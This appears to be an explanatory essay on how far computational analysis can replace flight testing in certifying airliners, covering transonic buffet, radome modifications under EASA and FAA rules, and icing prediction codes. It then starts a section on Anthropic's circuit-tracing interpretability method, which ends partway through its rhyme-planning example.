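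Suppose an aircraft cruises at a lift coefficient of 0.50, and buffet begins at its cruise Mach number when the coefficient reaches 0.65. In a turn, the lift coefficient rises in proportion to the load factor, so buffet begins at 0.65 / 0.50, or 1.3 g, the load factor of a level turn at a bank of about 40°. The FAA describes this 0.3 g margin as typical of airline practice and uses it as the starting point for the flights under paragraph (d).

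If the true figure for buffet onset were 0.63, the margin would be only 0.26 g. To restore it to 0.3 g, the aircraft would have to weigh about 3 percent less or cruise about 650 feet lower, where the air is about 3 percent denser. A small error in the boundary therefore has a modest but permanent effect on how airlines can use the aircraft.

### A boundary that depends on what a pilot can feel

No fixed level of shaking officially marks the onset of buffet. The manufacturer must establish the boundary from a pilot's judgement, or from measurements matched to a pilot's judgement. In some programmes, manufacturers have used a vertical acceleration of ±0.05 g at the pilot's station. The FAA cautions that the right figure varies between aircraft and that the accelerometer's response may affect the reading, so the manufacturer should check its particular accelerometer against a pilot's assessment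 before relying on it.

At ten cycles a second, an acceleration of ±0.05 g moves the pilot's seat only about an eighth of a millimetre above and below its resting position. To compute the boundary from first principles, an engineer would need to predict the unsteady pressures on the wing, how the structure carries the vibration to the cockpit, and the point at which a person notices it. Better CFD would improve only the pressure predictions.

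Engineers usually avoid the last two steps by looking for a sign of separation in the computed flow. They might take buffet to begin where the lift curve deviates from its straight part by a chosen amount, or where the pressure near the trailing edge starts to change quickly. These criteria are useful in design, but engineers have to calibrate them against aircraft that have already flown, and a new wing may not shake in the same way as those did.

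Manufacturers must also test what happens beyond the buffet boundary, because pilots will sometimes cross it by accident. On a swept wing, separation behind the shock can push the nose up, as in a low-speed stall, and this tightens the manoeuvre. Test pilots therefore pull past buffet onset, usually far enough to complete the recovery near 2.5 g, with the centre of gravity as far back as allowed. They check that any pitching is mild and that the aircraft responds predictably. They may stop earlier if the buffet is so strong that no pilot would keep pulling, but a stick shaker or ordinary stall warning is not sufficient reason to stop.

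The FAA considers it "extremely difficult" to determine compliance from recorded data in such violent manoeuvres, so it relies on the pilot's evaluation here too. It has also found that the worst behaviour doesn't always occur at the highest Mach number, weight and altitude. It has sometimes occurred at Mach numbers below M_MO, where buffet began near 2 g, so an engineer who computed only the corners of the envelope could miss it.

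### How well CFD predicts buffet

The OAT15A is much simpler than an aircraft because it is a single wing section with no engines and hardly any bending. Even so, unsteady RANS (RANS that follows slow changes in the average flow) gives very different answers depending on the turbulence model. With some models, the computed flow stays steady at 3.5°, where the real shock oscillated strongly, and starts to oscillate only at an angle about a degree higher. With others, buffet appears at 3.5°, often at a frequency fairly close to the measured one, but the shock may move too far or not far enough.

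A one-degree error would be serious on an airliner. If the lift coefficient rises by 0.1 per degree, the manufacturer in the example above would publish an onset of 0.65 when the true figure was 0.55, and buffet would begin at 1.1 g instead of 1.3 g. Passengers would feel it in an ordinary turn at 25° of bank. The error is also on the unsafe side, because the computation shows smooth flow where the real flow is already unsteady.

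Most of the evidence on complete aircraft shapes comes from AIAA's Drag Prediction Workshops. In 2012 and 2022, participants computed the flow over the Common Research Model at Mach 0.85 and increasing angles of attack. Their results agreed well near cruise but differed more as separation grew behind the shock. AIAA set up a working group on buffet for the eighth workshop.

Methods that directly compute the larger eddies describe deep buffet, where the shock and the separated region oscillate strongly, more realistically than RANS does. But they have to run for a long time, because the slowest oscillations last much longer than air takes to cross the wing. At the OAT15A's frequency, one cycle takes about 15 crossings. The Ames team's high-lift simulations took about an hour per crossing, and at that pace ten cycles would take more than six days for one combination of Mach number and angle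 of attack. A buffet boundary needs many combinations, and several of them would have to include the bending of the wing.

A manufacturer can use CFD to choose a new wing's shape and decide where to test first, but has no validated way to compute the buffet boundary in the flight manual. The FAA draft still requires flight tests for the whole boundary.

### Why a radome is an easier case

Before a company adds a radome, pilots have already flown the original aircraft to its dive speed and found no excessive vibration. The company has to show only that the radome doesn't change this result. If the computed flow over the modified aircraft has no new strong shock and no new separation, nothing would cause buffet, so the company doesn't have to predict how hard the aircraft would shake or whether a pilot would notice.

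A good radome also keeps the flow attached, and RANS is well suited to attached flow. Errors common to both versions of the aircraft partly cancel when the two are compared. If the computation shows a new separated region, the company can reshape the radome or fly the test.

In Europe, the company can use what regulators call an equivalent safety finding. This is a formal decision that an aircraft may depart from the letter of a rule because other measures make it equally safe. The current one is Issue 2 of EASA's *Vibration and Buffeting* (2024), dated 23 April 2024, which applies to large radomes and antenna fairings on the fuselage. The applicant may combine up to four kinds of evidence:

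1. Similarity to designs that EASA has already approved, taking into account the size, shape and position of the fairing, the aircraft it is on, and that aircraft's maximum speeds.
2. CFD that shows whether there is a shock, how strong it is, where it stands, and how much of the flow has separated.
3. A calculation of how the structure would respond, usually based on the CFD results.
4. Flight tests up to at least V_MO/M_MO, from which the analysis can extrapolate to the dive speed.

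The FAA draft has almost the same list but a different legal argument. In the agency's view, flying to the dive speed used to be the only valid way to show freedom from excessive vibration there. It now accepts that analysis can help decide whether a modification might invalidate the original finding. If the analysis shows that it wouldn't, the original flight demonstration remains valid and the words "demonstrated in flight" are still true of the aircraft. If the applicant can't show this, a pilot must fly the modified aircraft to V_DF/M_DF.

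The radome challenge described earlier concerns structural loads rather than buffet, but its speeds show how short the extrapolation is. That aircraft has a maximum operating Mach number of 0.89 and a dive Mach number of 0.96. If the flow pattern stayed the same, the forces at the same altitude would be only 16 percent higher at the dive speed, and tests at Mach 0.89 would be nearly enough. But a shock too weak to separate the flow at Mach 0.89 may be strong enough at 0.96. The company needs CFD to check for this change, and has to show that its code would predict it.

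### Validation has to include the shock

Both regulators want the applicant to compare its CFD with measurements, preferably from flight but otherwise from a wind tunnel, before they accept any conclusions from the CFD. The measurements should come from a similarly shaped modification in a similar position on a similar aircraft, at speeds up to V_DF/M_DF. The comparison should include flow details such as pressure distribution and the strength and position of shocks.

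A similar radome that passed its own flight tests probably had attached flow and no strong shock, so it may be a poor check on the analysis. EASA and the FAA say, in nearly identical words, that if the similar case doesn't contain the phenomena of interest (transonic shocks, separation caused by shocks, shock and boundary-layer interaction, and separated flow in general), the applicant should make a further comparison with another configuration that does.

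To see why, suppose two companies each compute the flow over a small radome with measured flow data, and then over a larger one that nobody has flown.

| | Small radome: peak Mach number | Small radome: flow | Large radome: peak Mach number | Large radome: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real aircraft | 1.10 | Attached | 1.40 | Separated |
| Company A's code | 1.10 | Attached | 1.40 | Separated |
| Company B's code | 1.10 | Attached | 1.40 | Attached |

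Company B's turbulence model makes the boundary layer too resistant to separation. Its results for the small radome are as good as Company A's, and a hundred more comparisons with small radomes would not distinguish the two codes. Company B would then have an excellent validation record and would report that the large radome is safe. A single comparison in a case where the shock is strong enough to separate the flow would reveal the fault.

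The requirement matters most when the applicant hopes to find no flow separation. A prediction of smooth flow could mean that the radome is well shaped or that the code failed to capture separation, and the computed flow looks the same either way. If the code does predict that a shock will separate the flow, that is at least evidence that it can produce separation.

Regulators do not require the second configuration to resemble the proposed radome. An applicant might therefore validate its code on a similar radome with attached flow and on a different shape, perhaps a wing, with separated flow. Neither comparison tests the code on a radome with separated flow. A turbulence model that correctly predicts where flow separates on a wing could still get this wrong where a radome meets the curved top of a fuselage. Someone at the agency has to judge whether the two comparisons together are good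 enough.

The regulator should also agree to the validation cases in advance. Otherwise a company could run its code on ten cases and submit only the four that matched. Agreeing in advance prevents this, although it doesn't make the comparison blind.

Both regulators generally expect a full Navier–Stokes code with "robust" turbulence modelling, which in practice can be RANS. This rules out simpler methods that ignore friction, since those can't predict separation. Neither regulator requires methods that compute eddies or sets a numerical tolerance, such as how far a computed shock may be from the measured one.

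### The engineers and the aircraft model

Both agencies count the competence of the person or organisation running the CFD as part of the validation, so the applicant has to show that its engineers have the experience to run the code and interpret its results. This is sensible given the finding at the high-lift workshops that good results still required expert knowledge.

The digital aircraft also differs from the real one, and the applicant should analyse how each difference affects the conclusion. EASA's examples include leaving out vortex generators, small gaps and the fairings over the flap mechanisms, simplifying the engines, and treating the structure as rigid. Vortex generators are small fins that delay separation by stirring fast air into the boundary layer. Omitting them tends to err on the safe side, because the computed flow separates too early. Omitting a fairing near the radome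 can be unsafe, because it could hide a shock that forms between the two.

The applicant must also consider the mesh, the turbulence model, where the boundary layer changes from laminar to turbulent, and the edges of the computed region. If those edges are too close to the aircraft, they disturb the flow around it, somewhat as the walls of a wind tunnel do.

The applicant can analyse only the critical flight conditions in detail, documenting how it chose them. This keeps the computing manageable, but it depends on knowing where problems are likely. The FAA found that in manoeuvres beyond buffet onset, the worst case was sometimes in the middle of the range, which is a reason to check the applicant's choices carefully.

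### Where EASA and the FAA differ

The main disagreement is about the flight to maximum operating speed, which pilots make to check for perceptible buffet under paragraph (d).

| | EASA, Issue 2 | FAA, draft Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications covered | Large radomes and antenna fairings on the fuselage; other fairings and protrusions case by case | External modifications in general |
| Flight to dive speed, after the agency accepts the analysis | Not required | May not be required |
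| Flight to maximum operating speed | Not required if the accepted analysis also covers paragraph (d) | Should still take place |

In Europe, a company can therefore put a large radome on an airliner without flight-testing it for buffet, if EASA accepts both the validation and the results. Under the FAA draft, a pilot should still fly the modified aircraft to V_MO/M_MO and confirm that no buffet occurs on the way.

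EASA used to take the same position. Its *Equivalent Safety Finding on CS 25.251(b)* (Issue 1) covered only paragraph (b) and still required the flight to V_MO/M_MO for paragraph (d). During the consultation, Embraer argued that the text was ambiguous about this flight and that the procedure might be more work than the test it replaced. Embraer wrote that, for an aircraft manufacturer, flying to the dive speed involves little more expense, time or risk than flying to V_MO/M_MO, so the manufacturer would gain little by adding a complicated analysis.

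EASA responded in its *CRD of Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding to CS 25.251(b)* that it wanted to spare applicants experimental flights outside the normal operating range. Flights under the finding could count as category 2 tests, which are less demanding than category 1 tests in the European system. Applicants could still fly to the dive speed if they preferred. The finding therefore mainly benefits companies that modify other manufacturers' aircraft and may not have the crews for high-speed test flying.

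For those companies, the FAA version removes most of the difficulty, since the remaining flight stays within speeds that the aircraft already reaches in service. That flight also checks the analysis directly, because a pilot would notice buffet caused by something missing from the digital model, such as a badly fitting edge. The check is only partial, since smooth flight at V_MO/M_MO doesn't rule out a shock at the dive speed, but it takes little effort for what it can catch. EASA's waiver removes this flight too, so the applicant relies entirely on similarity and computation before the aircraft returns to service.

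The FAA draft is the more permissive of the two about what a company may modify. Boeing asked EASA to extend Issue 1 to any external modification that might cause excessive vibration. EASA refused because that would have required defining the potential for excessive vibration and a way to demonstrate it. It wanted to limit the finding to modifications away from the surfaces that provide lift or control, which mostly means the fuselage. By 2024, it would consider other fairings case by case.

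EASA's caution has a good physical basis. A fairing on the fuselage can disturb the tail, but one near the wing can also alter the wing's shocks and so shift the whole buffet boundary. The FAA wants companies to check whether modifications that affect the flow around the wing change buffet onset or handling beyond it. If the modified aircraft can't meet the rule at its old speeds, the company may have to lower the dive speed and the maximum operating speed, keep the required gap between them, and reset the overspeed warning.

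### The FAA text is still a draft

The FAA published Change 2 for comment on 30 June 2026, with comments due by 26 August, according to ARSA's *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a monthly list from a trade association for aircraft repair companies. In late November, the FAA's website still listed *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes Including Change 1* (2018) as the active version. Change 2 no longer appeared in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, as expected after the deadline. The text was therefore not final, and the FAA may still revise it, including the part about flying to V_MO/M_MO.

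The delay probably matters less than it seems. In its comments to EASA on Issue 1, Boeing cited a standardised FAA issue paper on equivalent safety for this paragraph and asked EASA to match its wording. The FAA was therefore already handling such requests individually, and a company with a radome to certify can still propose the method to the agency while the draft is pending.

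## Icing: computed ice shapes and required flights in natural ice

A company that adds a radome can sometimes use analysis to avoid a buffet flight. The icing rule is stricter because it requires both analysis and flights, so even a perfect ice calculation would not remove the need to fly. Under section 25.1419 of part 25, in the eCFR's *Ice protection*, a manufacturer seeking approval for flight in icing must analyse its ice protection and fly the aircraft or its components in "measured natural atmospheric icing conditions". The European rule, in EASA's *CS 25.1411 General*, has the same wording.

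Much of icing certification still relies on analysis, because a manufacturer can compute the shape of the ice and then flight-test a solid copy of it.

### How ice grows on a wing

Clouds can contain supercooled droplets, which stay liquid well below 0°C and freeze when they hit a surface. In very cold air they freeze where they land and build up rime, a rough white ice that follows the front of the wing fairly closely. Nearer to 0°C, only part of the water freezes on impact, and the rest runs back along the surface before freezing. This forms glaze, a clearer ice that often grows into two horns, one above the leading edge and one below. Airflow tends to separate behind a horn, so the wing stalls at a lower angle of attack and produces less lift.

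### Three rules and two kinds of cloud

Section 25.1419 mainly covers the equipment that keeps ice off, such as heated leading edges and inflatable rubber boots, while Section 25.21(g) covers how the aircraft flies with the ice that remains. *Airplane Performance and Handling Qualities in Icing Conditions* (FAA, 2007) explains the background to Section 25.21(g). Until 2007, the manufacturer had to show that the aircraft could operate safely in icing, but the rules set no specific stall speed or climb performance for an iced wing.

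Most of the flight requirements now apply to the iced aircraft as well as the clean one. If ice would raise the minimum approach speed by more than 5 knots, for example, the manufacturer has to use the higher speed for landing in icing. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots when clean reaches that threshold when ice reduces its maximum lift by about 6.5 percent.

A sufficiently accurate calculation can replace a test under section 25.21(g), as it can elsewhere in the rules on flight, but it cannot replace the natural-icing flights required by section 25.1419.

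Both sections rely on *Appendix C to Part 25*, which defines icing clouds by their liquid water content, droplet size and temperature. The standard cloud for continuous icing is 17.4 nautical miles across, and its droplets have a typical diameter of up to 40 micrometres, about half the width of a human hair. Hood and Douglas, two Boeing engineers, note in *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing* that Appendix C was meant to include 99 percent of icing conditions.

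In 1994, a commuter airliner crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. A ridge of ice had formed behind its rubber de-icing boots in a cloud with larger drops than the certification rules then covered. In 2014, the FAA added section 25.1420 and Appendix O to cover these conditions. The eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25* covers freezing drizzle, in which the largest drops measure 100 to 500 micrometres, at altitudes up to 22,000 feet. It also covers freezing rain, which has drops larger than 500 micrometres, up to 12,000 feet.

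According to the FAA's *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022), the new section applies to aircraft with a maximum take-off weight below 60,000 pounds, or with reversible controls, which transmit air loads on the control surfaces back to the pilot. To comply, the manufacturer can show that the crew can detect large drops and escape safely, that the aircraft can operate in some Appendix O conditions and escape from the others, or that it can operate in all of them.

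### Flying with artificial ice

For ordinary icing, the manufacturer computes the ice that would build up in each phase of flight across the range of clouds in Appendix C. It picks the shape that would harm performance or handling most, makes a copy in a material such as foam, fibreglass or plastic, and fixes it to the wing and tail. Pilots then fly stalls, climbs and landings in clear air. FAA advisory circulars AC 20-73A and AC 25-25A cover this work.

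Artificial ice has practical advantages over natural ice. It doesn't melt or break off during a test, it has the same shape on every flight, and the crew can start with a small piece and work up. The manufacturer can also test the ice that an extreme cloud would produce without having to find one. Under AC 25-25A, the manufacturer should still make some flights in natural icing to corroborate what the pilots found with artificial ice.

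The computed shapes are fairly crude. Hood and Douglas say that most codes used for Appendix C predict how far back the droplets hit and the ice's total mass, height and general shape, but not individual feathers of ice. These predictions match icing-tunnel results reasonably well, and regulators have accepted such shapes as representative enough for certification.

Broeren, Potapczuk and colleagues (2016) report in *Ice-Accretion Test Results for Three Large-Scale Swept-Wing Models* that manufacturers were proposing to rely more on icing codes and less on tunnel tests and natural-icing flights. They say there were no high-quality public measurements of ice on large swept wings to check the codes against, so they ran their tests to provide some.

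### From air flow to a new wing shape

An ice-accretion code starts from the air flow around the clean wing, usually computed with RANS, and then calculates the droplets' paths. Air turns to pass around the wing, but droplets turn more slowly because of their inertia. At 100 metres per second, a droplet 20 micrometres across adjusts to a change in the air's direction over about 13 centimetres. For small droplets, that distance grows with the square of the diameter, so large drops fly almost straight and hit parts of the wing that small ones miss.

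The result of this step is the collection efficiency, β. It compares the water that hits a patch of surface with the water that would have crossed the same area in undisturbed air:

water caught per second = β × liquid water content × airspeed

Each square metre of surface catches about 32 grams of water a second when the collection efficiency (β) is 0.63, the air holds half a gram of liquid water per cubic metre and the airspeed is 103 metres per second.

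Next the code works out how much of that water freezes. Freezing releases about 334 kilojoules per kilogram. Warming supercooled water from −10°C to 0°C absorbs only about 42, so the droplets' own cold can freeze roughly an eighth of them. The passing air has to carry away most of the remaining heat. Ignoring evaporation and the cold of the droplets, the fraction that freezes is roughly

f = hΔT / (ṁL)

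where h is the heat transfer coefficient (how readily the air removes heat from the surface), ΔT is how far the air at the surface is below freezing, ṁ is the water caught per second and L is the heat released by freezing. Suppose that 30 grams a second land on a square metre and the air is 5 degrees below freezing. Freezing all of it means removing about 10 kilowatts. If h is 1,000 watts per square metre per degree, the air removes 5 kilowatts and half the water freezes. If h is 500, a quarter freezes. If h is 2,000, all of it does, and there is no water left to run back and form horns.

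*GlennICE 2.1 Capabilities and Results* (Wright, Rigby and colleagues, 2022) describes how NASA's GlennICE code computes ice growth. The code calculates an energy balance on each small face of the surface and passes the unfrozen water to the next face, repeating this until no water is left to move. It then grows the ice at right angles to the surface, by an amount that conserves mass.

Ice changes the air flow, so ideally the code builds a new mesh around the iced wing and repeats the calculation, but engineers often skip this. *Boeing LEWICE3D Summaries* (Malone and Provax, 2023) reports that Boeing uses a single time step, which assumes that the rates of droplet catch and heat removal stay constant throughout icing.

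### Roughness, density and scallops

The heat transfer coefficient is hard to predict because ice is rough, and a rough surface disturbs the air next to it and loses heat faster. The roughness depends on how much of the water freezes, which in turn depends on the heat transfer. GlennICE repeats the calculation until the values converge. An approximate formula for roughness, which includes a limit chosen by the user, determines the values it converges on.

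Density causes a different problem, because the code calculates a mass of ice and has to convert it to a thickness. Solid ice weighs 917 kilograms per cubic metre, but ice on a wing can contain a lot of air. If the patch with a β of 0.63 catches water for 20 minutes and all of it freezes, it gains about 39 kilograms of ice per square metre. That ice is 4 centimetres thick at a density of 975 kilograms per cubic metre and 11 at a density of 350. Teams at a 2021 workshop used both densities for the same wing.

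The lowest densities are for swept wings, the kind airliners have. Under some conditions, ice on these wings grows as scallops, also called lobster tails, which are rows of curved ridges with gaps between them. Broeren and colleagues grew ice on three large models of an airliner wing in NASA's icing tunnel. They got rime in the coldest air, scallops at total temperatures (which include the warming of air brought to rest against the wing) of about −11°C to −6°C, and irregular glaze in warmer air. *Utilization of Streamtubes to Analyze the Physical Interaction of a Dispersed Cloud*, a NASA paper, says that much of the physics behind scallops is still not well understood.

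Most codes grow a continuous layer of ice instead of ridges. To compare computed ice with real ice, engineers laser-scan the real ice, cut the scan into slices along the span, and draw the outermost outline of all the slices. That outline encloses the gaps between ridges, so a code can match it only by assuming a very low ice density. For one swept wing, Wright and colleagues ran GlennICE with densities of 200 and 300 kilograms per cubic metre. They chose these densities to match the measured outline, so the good agreement they report with experiment is weak evidence about other wings, as with the Ames team's transition threshold. They also report that the code needs a better density model for scallops.

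### Ice Prediction Workshops

AIAA held its first Ice Prediction Workshop online in July 2021, with 21 teams. *Summary from the 1st AIAA Ice Prediction Workshop* (Laurendeau, Bourgault-Côté and colleagues) compares the teams' results with each other and with tunnel measurements. Teams could choose from eight main and eight optional cases, and only four teams ran all the main ones.

| Shape and conditions | Quantity | Result |
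|---|---|---|
| Swept tail, 21-micrometre drops | Collection efficiency 10 cm from the leading edge | Codes differed by 0.059 |
| Swept tail, 92-micrometre drops | Same | Codes differed by 0.160 |
| Flap behind a wing and slat, 21-micrometre drops | Collection efficiency | Within about 0.1 of measurement |
| Flap behind a wing and slat, 92-micrometre drops | Same | About 0.2 too low at one point |
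| Straight wing section, rime | Ice per metre of span | 0.334 to 0.382 kg |
| Straight wing section, glaze | Same | 0.248 to 0.501 kg |
| Straight wing section, glaze | Shape of the two horns | Correct in 3 of 22 data sets |
| Wing swept by 30°, glaze | Ice thickness at the very front | Within 1 cm in 7 of 13 data sets |

The codes predicted rime well. Rime forms when water freezes on impact, so its shape depends mostly on the droplets' paths. For glaze, the largest predicted ice mass was twice the smallest. Eighteen of the 22 data sets matched the ice thickness at the very front of the wing section, but almost none matched the horns, which affect lift more. A NATO comparison published in 2001 had also found that results varied much more for glaze than for rime.

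Heat transfer probably explains much of this. At one point on the straight wing section, the teams' heat transfer coefficients differed by a factor of four, the same ratio as in the example above. On the swept wing, most teams agreed closely on how much water the front of the wing caught, but their coefficients ranged from 200 to 950. Laurendeau and colleagues could not separate heat transfer from other possible causes, such as the number of time steps.

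The tunnel measurements were also imperfect. When NASA repeated the glaze run, the horns formed in similar places but at different sizes, and different ways of tracing the ice gave noticeably different outlines. Even so, three correct results out of 22 is poor, because the measurements were public before the workshop and the teams could have checked their codes against them.

The second workshop met in Vienna in June 2023. AIAA's *2nd Ice Prediction Workshop Welcome and Introduction* (2023) lists 15 participating organisations and three shapes. Two shapes came from the large swept wing that NASA had tested, and the third was a small straight wing at low speed. *Results post-processing for code-to-code comparison* (Blanchet, Zayni and colleagues, 2023) covers between 14 and 18 data sets for each of nine cases. Some teams computed the ice growth in a single step, and one used as many as 60.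 Some assumed the density of solid ice, while others assumed a third to two thirds of that density.

This time the teams' computed air flows differed before any ice had formed. *Ice Prediction Workshop Proposal for a V&V Technical Focus Group* (Ozoroski, 2024) reports "drastic differences" in the air pressures and in the line where the oncoming air divides to pass over and under the wing. The teams were therefore applying their icing codes to different flows, which widened the spread in the computed ice. Ozoroski, an engineer at NASA's Glenn Research Center, proposed an easier case at zero angle of attack, in which each team would use the same ice density if it could and show that a finer mesh no longer changed its results.

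AIAA scheduled a third workshop, again online, for 21 to 24 September 2026. It announced that the main subjects would be verification, validation and better ways to measure the difference between two ice shapes. So icing researchers were still setting up basic checks that the high-lift workshops had used for years.

### The wrong ice and the wrong lift

To predict an iced aircraft's stall speed entirely by computation, engineers must predict both the shape of the ice and the lift the wing loses because of it. The 2021 glaze case is an example of an error in the predicted ice shape.

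To isolate the second error, engineers need a wing with ice of known shape. They have compared WMLES with wind-tunnel measurements of an 8.9 percent scale model of the large swept wing, fitted with artificial ice. WMLES agreed well with the measurements on a moderately fine mesh when the ice was a detailed copy of real ice, including its roughness, but it needed a much finer mesh for a smoothed version of the same ice. The reason is probably that jagged ice fixes where the air separates, while on smooth ice the separation point depends on the boundary layer. A mesh validated on one ice shape could therefore give the wrong lift for another.

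The two errors can add up. Suppose an aircraft stalls at 120 knots when clean and the real ice removes 30 percent of its maximum lift.

| Ice | How the lift is found | Loss of maximum lift | Stall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ice | Measured | 30% | 143 knots |
| Predicted ice, with horns too small | Measured, using an artificial copy | 20% | 134 knots |
| Predicted ice, with horns too small | Computed | 15% | 130 knots |

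An approach speed of 1.23 times the predicted stall speed of 130 knots would be 160 knots, only 12 percent above the true stall speed. The errors can also cancel, as they did for some RANS entries at the 2017 high-lift workshop.

Flying with artificial ice removes the error in computing lift, because the pilots measure the lift. The error in the computed ice shape remains, and manufacturers deal with it mostly by choosing a shape at least as harmful as any the aircraft is likely to meet. To do that, they need to know something about which differences in shape matter. Cook, Malone and Maragno (2021), in *Boeing LEWICE2D and LEWICE3D summaries*, found that the codes agreed well with tunnel tests in several areas, but could not say whether the remaining differences in shape would have a measurable effect on lift and drag.

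### What natural ice can reveal

Section 25.1419 says the natural-icing flights are to verify the analysis, demonstrate that the ice protection works, and "check for icing anomalies". Anomalies are the hardest to find any other way. An engineer runs an icing code on the surfaces where ice seems likely to matter, and may not think of the hinge, drain or antenna where it collects. Ice melted by a heated leading edge may also run back as water and freeze behind it. After a flight through a real cloud, the crew can check the whole aircraft for ice.

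Icing tunnels hold only part of an aircraft. Broeren and colleagues used wing models with a full-size leading edge, a shortened section behind it, and no twist or taper. Their flow computations suggested that these models would form the right ice on the leading edge, but the models could not show what happens further back or on the tail.

Natural clouds also differ from the ones that engineers specify. Laurendeau and colleagues report two tunnel runs with the same amount of water and the same median drop size, 21.5 micrometres. The wing collected 21 percent more ice in the run where drop sizes clustered around two values instead of one. Natural clouds may contain ice crystals too, and Hood and Douglas cite research that found them mixed with liquid drops in about 40 percent of icing events. Crystals can wear away ice that has already formed, and pieces of ice can break off in flight.

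Instruments on the aircraft have to record the water content, drop sizes and temperature during the flights, so that engineers can put those values into the code and compare the ice it predicts with the ice on the wing. Without these measurements, a thin layer of ice might mean that the code predicts too much ice, or only that the cloud was mild.

Most clouds the crew meets will be milder than the one that produces the critical ice shape, since Appendix C covers all but the rarest conditions. The crew cannot count on finding a cloud that has the right drop size and temperature and lasts long enough. Natural flights therefore mostly test the code in moderate icing, and the manufacturer relies on the code and a cautious choice of shape for extreme conditions.

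The rule also allows flights in simulated icing, where a tanker aircraft sprays water ahead of the test aircraft. But the ice this produces can be larger than ice from natural clouds and have a different shape. The US Air Force has retired its KC-135 icing tanker, and Hood and Douglas know of no replacement.

### Large drops, where every method is weak

Finding the right cloud is much harder under Appendix O. To write the appendix, researchers flew campaigns in search of large drops and recorded 48,301 observations of icing, each 30 seconds long, or about 400 hours in total. They could use only 2,444 of them, largely because ice crystals had spoiled the others. The part of the appendix for clouds with a median drop size above 40 micrometres is based on 640 observations, or a little over five hours. A manufacturer would have to find such a cloud at its most severe and stay in it.

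The appendix also specifies 45 minutes of holding in a cloud 17.4 nautical miles across. At 200 knots, an aircraft would cross that cloud almost nine times in that time. Hood and Douglas object that the underlying data were averages over no more than five minutes, and suspect that the 45 minutes came from the guidance for Appendix C.

Icing tunnels are a poor substitute for flight in natural large-drop icing. In a tunnel, large drops fall noticeably under gravity, lag behind the air and may still be 10 degrees warmer than the air when they reach the model. Fixing this for drizzle alone might take a tunnel with a narrowing section about 175 metres long. Some tunnels also produce up to four times as much water as Appendix O allows for in its larger-drop clouds.

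Nobody has validated the codes across Appendix O because good measurements are lacking. The codes predict rough ice over much of the wing, including places behind the slats that manufacturers cannot easily heat. Hood and Douglas argue that if this were accurate, large airliners should already have had accidents, but they know of none that lost control because of large-drop icing. The codes may predict too much ice, or large aircraft may have features or margins from Appendix C that protect them. The safety record doesn't show which explanation is right, so engineers can't use it to correct the codes for a new type of wing.

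The FAA's *Compliance of Transport Category Airplanes with Certification Requirements* (2014) gives guidance for ordinary and large-drop icing. According to Hood and Douglas, it proposes combining engineering judgement with flight tests, and says flights may be the main evidence for freezing rain. They call this unrealistic, because a manufacturer would learn how the ice affects its aircraft only after spending billions on the design. They speak for manufacturers who want a simpler way to comply, but it is hard to dismiss their report that no aircraft had shown direct compliance more than ten years after the rule took effect.

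Existing designs have other routes. Conventional airliners above the US weight limit are exempt if they don't have reversible controls, and EASA accepts a comparison with similar aircraft that have made at least two million flights without an accident or serious incident in large-drop icing. An entirely new design has no such fleet for comparison. NASA has begun collecting data for one of these, an airliner with long, thin wings held up by struts. Engineers grew ice on a model of the wing in a tunnel, and they plan to use the ice shapes to validate GlennICE and guide later tests with artificial ice (NASA, 2025).

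## Tracing a language model's computation to predict its outputs

Developers of language models would also like analysis to replace some tests, especially for inputs that nobody has tried. Engineers can compute an air flow from general equations, but the only exact description of a language model is the network itself, and running the network on an input is already a test. A developer who wants to predict the model's behaviour without a test needs a simpler description of the network, and evidence that this description also holds for inputs that were not used to build it.

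Circuit tracing, which the AI company Anthropic published in two papers in March 2025, is one of the most detailed attempts at such a description. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

### Building a readable substitute

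A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer mainly consists of attention, which moves information from one token to another, and a block of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each token separately. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the neuron blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". Training minimises the sum

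error in reproducing the blocks' outputs + penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features at zero, so a researcher has fewer to read. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.

The substitute is far from a perfect copy. In an 18-layer research model, it gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident, which excluded the most obvious continuations. The 50 percent figure does not apply to Haiku, whose substitute had an error of 21.7 percent in reproducing the blocks' outputs, compared with about 11.5 percent for the research model.

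To study a single prompt, the researchers run the original model on it, record how far the substitute's values differ at each layer and token, and add those differences to the substitute as fixed error terms. They also hold the substitute's attention fixed at its values from that run. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

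### Drawing the graph and testing it

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, the error terms and earlier features. For an earlier feature,

contribution = its activation × the weight between the two features

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 and weight 1 contributes 3, for a total of 5.

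An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software keeps only the most influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms, and the graph explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. Researchers group similar features by hand to make the graph readable.

The graph describes the corrected substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by running the original again with a group of features suppressed or added, and checking whether the output changes as the graph implies. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in Haiku and added "California" ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

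### A rhyme planned at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model writes one token at a time, they expected it to choose the rhyme only on reaching the end of the line. Instead, the graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line:

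1. The word "it" at the end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with it.
2. These activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
3. The "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line.
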